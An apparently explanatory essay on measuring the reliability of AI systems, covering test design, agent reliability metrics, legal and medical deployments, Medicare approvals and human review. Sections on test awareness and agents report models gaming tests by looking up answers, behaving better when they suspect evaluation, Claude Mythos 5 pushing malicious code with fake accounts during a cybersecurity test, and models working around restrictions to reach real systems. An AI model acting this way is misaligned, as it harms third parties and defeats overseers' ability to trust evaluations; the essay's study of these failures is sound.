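Errors can be highly concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small models on several school maths problems, using about 100,000 variants of each. On a problem about coloured balls, around 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. Models from Alibaba and Google had similar weak points on other problems.

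If testers draw cases at random from real use, the bound on the average failure rate holds even when failures are concentrated in certain kinds of cases. But a hospital's cases do not arrive at random, so a new clinic could send it hundreds of letters with the feature that confuses the model. The hospital would then see a failure rate far above the average.

Kim and colleagues also used this pattern to reduce the amount of testing needed. Their method starts with a random sample, finds features that failures have in common, and then samples cases with those features more often. To correct for this oversampling, it gives each such failure less weight. If a feature occurs in 2% of all cases but in half of the new sample, each failure with that feature counts as 1/25 of a failure. In the best case, this reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of about 156. However, the method needs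 some failures to learn from, and it works on problems whose parts a computer can vary systematically. A patient's notes are much harder to vary in this way.

A clean test record also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months, and a hospital can check 1,000 letters in that time. If the hospital starts again with each version, its own tests will never support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%, however many years it continues. It could save the letters and run them through every new version, which takes little work once pharmacists have written the correct lists. But the saved letters will gradually become less typical as treatments change. They also stop being a fair test if staff adjust the model's instructions until it passes.

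Finally, the testers need to know the right answers. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail on 1% of cases. Answer keys can be much worse. Researchers found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer service test. Undetected failures are more dangerous because they make a model look more reliable than it is. If checkers notice only 80% of the model's failures, a clean result on 300 cases supports a failure rate below 3 / (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, instead of 1%.

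Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes a different problem with GAIA, a test of general office and research tasks. The models could open a file that contained the answers, and in many cases they went straight to copies of the test online. The researchers have since blocked these routes, but a score earned by looking up answers is not evidence that a model can do the tasks.

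### Measuring how models fail

Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model fails. Rabanser and colleagues studied agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, and borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A consistent agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and a robust one copes with changed conditions. A predictable agent gives confidence figures that indicate when it will fail, and a safe one limits the harm when it does.

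| Dimension | Main measure | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | (2 × success rate − 1)² for each task, averaged over tasks | Success in five of five runs scores 1, four of five 0.36, and three of five 0.04 |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 | 80% normally and 68% with reworded instructions scores 0.85 |
| Predictability | 1 − Brier score | A Brier score of 0.16 gives 0.84 |
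| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of violations) | Violations in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, give 0.98 |

Their 12 metrics also cover whether an agent takes similar steps each time, how much its costs vary, and how well it works with faulty tools. An agent that fails a task every time gets the top score for consistency on that task. This is deliberate, because people can avoid giving an agent a task it always fails.

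How consistently a model fails also affects which remedy will work. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of questions, while the other has an independent 10% chance of failing each time it answers any question. Asking the second model three times and taking the majority answer reduces its error rate to 2.8%. Voting doesn't help the first model, so someone has to find out which questions it gets wrong. Voting also can't help once an agent has sent a payment.

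Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. The models attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

Over those two years, accuracy improved substantially, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models had better calibrated confidence and broke fewer rules, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least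 as consistent as larger ones.

The newest models on Princeton's tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The researchers also corrected an error in their consistency formula, which had given any task with mixed results a score of zero, but the overall trend remained.

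Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from the scoring. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent still gets 0.69, partly because rewording the instructions can't do much harm to an agent that already fails most tasks. Reliability therefore had less room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. They think moving from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as moving from 90% to 99%, so they don't expect agents to reach perfect reliability in about three years, as a straight-line projection of the trend would suggest.

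The researchers leave safety out of the overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that does severe harm in one task in 100 still scores 0.99. The tests are also far too small to measure rare failures. If an agent completed all 26 τ-bench tasks without a serious error, the upper bound on its error rate would still be about 11%. The framework is better suited to comparing agents and finding their common weaknesses.

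### Serious failures in answers about tenancy law

In their tenancy law study, Liang and colleagues added safeguards one at a time and tested each setup on the same 300 questions. The safeguards greatly reduced serious failures but hardly changed accuracy, which shows that systems with similar accuracy can differ greatly in serious failures.

| Each setup adds to the one before | Right answers | Serious failures |
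|---|---|---|
| Answers from retrieved documents | 82.3% | 20.7% |
| Checks that sources apply to the tenant's situation | 83.0% | 15.7% |
| Builds the answer from selected evidence | 83.7% | 11.7% |
| Checks statements against the cited evidence | 83.7% | 8.0% |
| Can ask for a missing fact, decline or refer the tenant elsewhere | 84.0% | 5.7% |

Accuracy counted only whether the substance of an answer matched the reference answer. A response could get the right result from a rule that did not apply, or state it confidently when a missing fact might have changed it. Two legal experts independently looked for seven kinds of serious failure:

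- materially wrong legal information
- law from the wrong jurisdiction or type of tenancy
- an invented or untraceable citation
- an unsupported deadline, amount, remedy, power or obligation
- a dangerous omission or unsafe advice
- unjustified certainty about an important legal point
- answering when the system should have asked for more information, declined or referred the tenant to someone else.

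A single serious failure disqualified a response, however good the rest was. The third and fourth setups had identical accuracy, but serious failures fell from 35 to 24. A landlord or tenants' charity comparing the setups on accuracy alone would have missed that drop. The last step mainly improved the system's choice of whether to answer, raising the share of questions on which it chose the right type of response from 69.0% to 88.7%.

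The study was large enough to show that the safeguards together made a difference, but not to establish a low failure rate. The 95% interval for the final system's failure rate runs from 3.6% to 8.9%. The rate was highest on questions about access, privacy and protection, at 9.1%, and lowest on the condition and use of the property, at 3.4%. If the test had the same mix of topics as the full set of 2,000 questions, there were only about four failures on the first topic and two on the second, which is weak evidence that one is riskier. Liang and colleagues also note that their questions were simpler than many real tenants' accounts of their problems.

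### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better as a result, its test results don't represent its behavior in real use, and running more tests of the same kind won't solve the problem.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. This may not have changed its behaviour. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed the activation pattern associated with tests, so good behaviour can depend on a model's awareness that it might be in a test.

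Suppose a model breaks no rules in 3,000 tests, but in 96% of them it considers that it may be being tested. If it behaves differently when it does not suspect a test, only the other 120 tests are evidence of that behavior, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. Some of those 120 may not count either, since Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes showed internal signs of suspicion that it never stated.

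A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

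Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief that nobody was real may therefore have been an excuse rather than the cause of its attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

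Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement. A hospital would want to know which, because only better training would still help after testing ended.

Evaluation awareness matters most for contracts about what a model will not do, such as deceive its users, exceed its permissions or secretly favour one company's drugs. A model could keep such a contract when its input looks like a test and break it otherwise. The problem is smaller for a contract to list every drug in a letter, because a model has no obvious reason to omit drugs only in real use. It might still answer more carefully when a question looks like an exam. The hospital can also mix old letters with new ones and send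 them all through its usual software, which leaves the model little basis for telling them apart. It is much harder to build a convincing test of whether a model would misuse a bank account.

### Staged release and monitoring

A hospital can reduce its dependence on artificial tests by expanding real use only as fast as the evidence allows. It might first run the model in the background on 300 letters while pharmacists write their own lists. If the model makes no serious errors, the hospital could introduce it on one ward and have a pharmacist check every list until 3,000 have had no serious errors. The bound on the serious error rate would then be 0.1%, based on real letters. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of no serious errors would be about 91% over the next 300 letters but only 9% over the next 30,000, so the hospital should not stop checking lists on every ward at once.

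Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to full use. They would demand more of an agent that acts alone than of one whose work a person approves first.

Staged release offers little protection against a failure that is both very rare and irreversible, because the first sign may be a patient's death. Monitoring can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model processes 100,000 letters a year for a hospital, each with a drug list, and leaves a vital drug off one list in 10,000. About ten lists a year will have the error. If pharmacists check a random 5% of lists, they have about a 60% chance of checking none of those ten. They would catch more of these errors by concentrating on patients with long or unusual drug lists, if that is where the model tends to fail.

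Even when records are complete, a search can miss failures if it leaves some of the records out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the company did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found no other cases as severe. A hospital's task is harder in one respect, because a transcript may look normal even when a drug is missing, and staff may notice only when the patient falls ill.

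Sharing incident reports can reveal patterns that no single hospital would see. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends learning from aviation, where staff can report incidents anonymously to a central system. A hospital that discovers one missing drug may treat it as an isolated mistake. If 50 hospitals reported similar omissions, someone could check whether all of them involved the same drug.

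## What has happened in medicine, law and other serious uses

Clinics, courts and public agencies already use language models, and the evidence on how well this works varies in strength. Exam questions provide the weakest evidence because they already contain the relevant facts. Simulated cases also test whether the model can gather those facts through questions. Trials with real users also show whether people give the model the necessary information and use its answers well. Outcomes in routine use matter most, since a better diagnosis matters little if the patient's health doesn't improve. But outcomes are easy to misread without a comparison group, so the best evidence comes from trials that give some clinicians access to the model at random and then follow their patients.

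### Simulated patients

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to imitate a panel of doctors. The study appeared in *Science* in October. MAI-DxO chooses questions and tests, and updates its working diagnosis after each result. On more than 300 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult textbooks and the internet. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. MAI-DxO's investigations also cost less than the physicians', according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*.

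The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the system was about four times as accurate as physicians who were not allowed to look anything up. In the *Science* study, where physicians could use reference materials, it was 2.3 times as accurate. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that doctors would also normally refer such hard cases to specialists or discuss them as a team, and the study tested neither.

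Much of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the earlier version, OpenAI's o3 was right in 78.6% of cases without the panel and 79.9% with it. The panel reduced the simulated cost per case from $7,850 to $2,397. A hospital that replaced the underlying model would therefore be changing the part that most affects accuracy.

In the simulation, another language model held the case file and revealed a finding whenever the system asked for it. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and miss appointments. All the hard cases came from patients with a serious or unusual illness, so the simulation could not measure how often the system would send a healthy person for a biopsy. Microsoft and a Boston hospital plan to test the system next on triage in emergency waiting rooms.

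Models have also done well on real patients' records. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that o1 worked from text alone, whereas a doctor can also see that a patient is pale or struggling to breathe. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors need that list to decide which dangerous possibilities to rule out first.

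UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes a test of 16 models on 1,000 questions about fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to errors and manipulation. The models consistently did worse on these than on ordinary questions of medical knowledge. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and did better on average than the four models chosen for comparison. Telling the models to behave safely improved their results only slightly and inconsistently.

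The models did worst on race. The researchers gave them cases that were identical except for the patient's demographics, and asked them to predict the risk of death or the cost of care. A model counted as fair on a question only if its prediction did not change. The average score for race was 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5. This is a strict standard, and it may be the wrong one for sex, because men and women with the same illness can face different risks. The newest models may also do better, since the project began with models of GPT-4's generation, which are covered in an earlier version of the study, *Ensuring Safety and Trust*. But a score of 0.11 is far too low for a hospital to trust a model to treat patients of different races alike.

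### Patients who ask a chatbot

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether language models help members of the public assess symptoms. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in Britain and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

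When researchers gave medical scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than people who did not use a model.

Some users left out important symptoms, and others received the right suggestion among several but did not pick it. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, but these simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fail. This is a reason for caution about MAI-DxO, which has so far received its information only from a simulated source. The three models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only another trial with real users could show whether that is enough.

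### The Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's electronic notes in the background and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 106 clinicians, some with the tool and some without, across 39,849 visits. Those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025). Patients' reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly between the two groups.

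In 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial of the tool that measured patient outcomes. ReachMD reports that the researchers gave the tool to 52 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, while another 51 used the same record system without it. The trial involved more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool kept better notes and planned treatment better, and ReachMD adds that their patients' antibiotic-related costs were lower. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe.

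The trial was too small to settle whether the tool improves patients' health. With about 4,800 patients in each group and a failure rate near 2%, the results are compatible with anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. That range runs from preventing nearly a fifth of failures to increasing them by more than a third. (It would be wider still after allowing for similarities between patients who saw the same clinician.)

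Better decisions may also do little for most patients in primary care. About 98% had no treatment failure even without the tool, so many of the mistakes it prevents would have done no harm within two weeks. The benefit could lie in rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician, Njeri, who says the tool led her to refer a child whose illness she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit limited to a few such cases, but one clinician's account is not enough to show that the benefit exists.

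AI Consult's design may matter as much as its model. The clinician writes her notes before the tool comments on them, which resembles the arrangement in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment where people made their own choice before seeing the AI's. A hospital could not assume the same results if GPT-4o wrote the treatment plan and the clinician approved it.

### Invented cases in court

Nobody has run a comparable trial in law, but courts publish their decisions, so outsiders can count one kind of error. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where someone relied on material invented by AI. The database had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks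 (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and does not consider invented material a major problem overall. Lawyers' use of AI has probably grown at the same time, in which case the error rate has fallen faster than the number of cases. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms for the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

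The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, though, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written material. Charlotin also explains that it covers only court decisions. If neither the judge nor the other side looks up a fake case, the mistake is not counted.

Experienced lawyers still cite non-existent cases. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes *The Guardian*, describes a senior prosecutor in England who cited one to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialist legal research tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents.

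Almost any check would have caught the invented cases. Anyone can enter a citation into a free website and see whether the case exists. Other errors are harder to find. A real case may not support the point a brief cites it for, and someone has to read the case to find out. A later court may have overturned it, and checking that usually requires a paid research service. Hicks also describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped a client's good arguments. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice these mistakes.

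Suppose a brief cites 20 cases. Confirming that they exist takes about 20 minutes, at a minute each, but reading them for 20 minutes each takes almost seven hours. As models stop inventing cases, more of the remaining errors will be ones that can be found only by reading the cases. For example, a brief can reach a sensible conclusion from law that does not support it, as some of the tenancy answers did in Liang and colleagues' study.

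### Medicare approvals

A US government pilot uses AI to help decide which treatments Medicare will pay for. Medicare is public health insurance, mainly for people over 65. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) explains that doctors in the six states must get approval for 15 treatments the government considers prone to overuse or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor uploads the reasons for the treatment, and an AI system run by a private company assesses them. If the system denies the request, a clinician at the company must review the decision.

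The government promised answers within 72 hours, but a representative of Washington state's medical association says some patients have waited four weeks or longer. Doctors report unexpected denials and technical faults, and some companies have struggled to explain their decisions. One 83-year-old with a painful spinal condition was denied an injection three times and learned only at the third denial that AI was involved.

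These are serious complaints about the programme, but they do not show how often the model is wrong. The government chose to require approval, which would delay some treatments even if every decision were correct. The long waits could come from faulty software or too few reviewers. A denial may also follow Medicare's rules correctly when those rules serve the patient badly.

The companies also have a financial incentive to deny coverage, because Medicare pays them a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. A company can profit even from a wrongful denial if nobody overturns it. A perfectly accurate model would not remove that incentive, since the company also sets the model's threshold for denial and employs the reviewer.

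Independent clinicians could judge a random sample of requests to separate the model's errors from the programme's. Suppose 900 patients qualify for treatment and the model denies 90 of them, an error rate of 10%. If the company's reviewers overturn 60 of these denials, 3.3% of qualifying patients are still denied treatment. If they overturn only ten, 8.9% are, even though the model is the same. Counting successful appeals would miss wrongful denials, because many sick people will give up before they win one.

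### Agents acting on real systems

An AI agent that can submit forms or change files can do harm without giving anyone a wrong answer. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

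In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An accuracy test would not measure this kind of failure. An agent that fills in every field of a form correctly could get full marks even though it should not have sent the form. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score comes closer because it counts violations and their severity, but it omits how long people take to notice them. The delay matters because failures can accumulate. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in 10,000 is a serious breach, it will commit one about every 50 days. A company that takes two months to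 discover the first breach will usually have had a second by then.

People's mistakes contribute too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, in the incidents Anthropic had recently disclosed, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Cutting the connection is more dependable than relying on the model to respect a restriction, but it rules out tasks that need the internet.

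### Whether human review catches the errors

Most of these uses depend on a person to catch the model's mistakes. This is less reliable than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when there is good evidence that the system is wrong.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced group classified about 45% correctly and the least experienced about 20%. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also did worse when they saw a biased model's predictions.

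Bad advice from a language model can also make doctors less accurate. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. Those given only sound advice scored about 85%, while those given advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%.

These were experiments with many planted errors. In routine use, a reviewer may see 200 good recommendations before a bad one, which gives her less reason to stay alert.

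Fear of being sued may also discourage doctors from overruling a model. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research in which mock jurors considered two hypothetical malpractice cases. In each, a radiologist missed something on a scan and the patient suffered serious harm. When the AI had flagged the problem, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also missed it.

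The jurors' reaction is understandable, because an alarm that proved right is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen the problem. But a radiologist has to decide before anyone knows which alarms are right. Suppose an AI system flags 50 scans, of which five show a real problem. A radiologist who dismisses all 45 false alarms and one real one has overruled the system correctly in 45 cases out of 46, but a jury will hear only about the case she got wrong. She could protect herself by ordering further tests for all 50 patients, but 45 of them do not need the tests.

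Mock juries are an imperfect guide to real ones, and there are few legal precedents so far. The effect also gives radiologists a reason to follow up false alarms, but no reason to ignore an abnormality that the AI missed. Mock jurors who learned the system's error rate were less likely to blame the radiologist, so publishing error rates could help doctors in court as well as in the clinic. The same researchers found that double-checking the AI's results could also reduce the risk, if doctors have time.

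Doctors may end up with a responsibility they cannot realistically fulfill. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulator. A hospital that relies on human review should test its reviewers as it would test the model, by adding known errors to their normal work and counting how many they catch. If a reviewer has 30 seconds per case and catches one error in ten, the hospital should not describe her as a safeguard.

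### Which uses would satisfy which view

None of these uses relies on an explanation of how the model works, so someone who thinks trust requires understanding would find little to approve of. The Medicare pilot is the hardest to defend on this view. Under Rudin's proposal, a readable checklist would be preferable where Medicare's coverage rules are already explicit, unless an opaque model did better.

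AI Consult comes closest to having the record of reliability that some people want, because it has been tested in a randomised trial, for a specific task in specific clinics. The trial supports trusting the tool to improve clinicians' decisions, but not yet to make patients healthier. MAI-DxO has been tested only in simulations and on past records, and Bean and colleagues' results count against relying on advice about symptoms from the chatbots they tested.

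Courts have the clearest accountability. A named lawyer is responsible for each brief, a judge can punish that lawyer for invented citations, and the ruling is usually public. The clinicians in Kenya also kept full responsibility for their patients. But in the Medicare pilot, a patient may not know that AI was used in the decision. Anthropic's report on its agents relied on the company to find and disclose its own failures.

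Checking that a cited case exists is quick and leaves little room for doubt, which makes it an almost ideal check for people who would judge each answer separately. A Medicare denial could also be fairly easy to check if it named the rule the patient failed to meet, since the doctor could compare that rule with the patient's notes.
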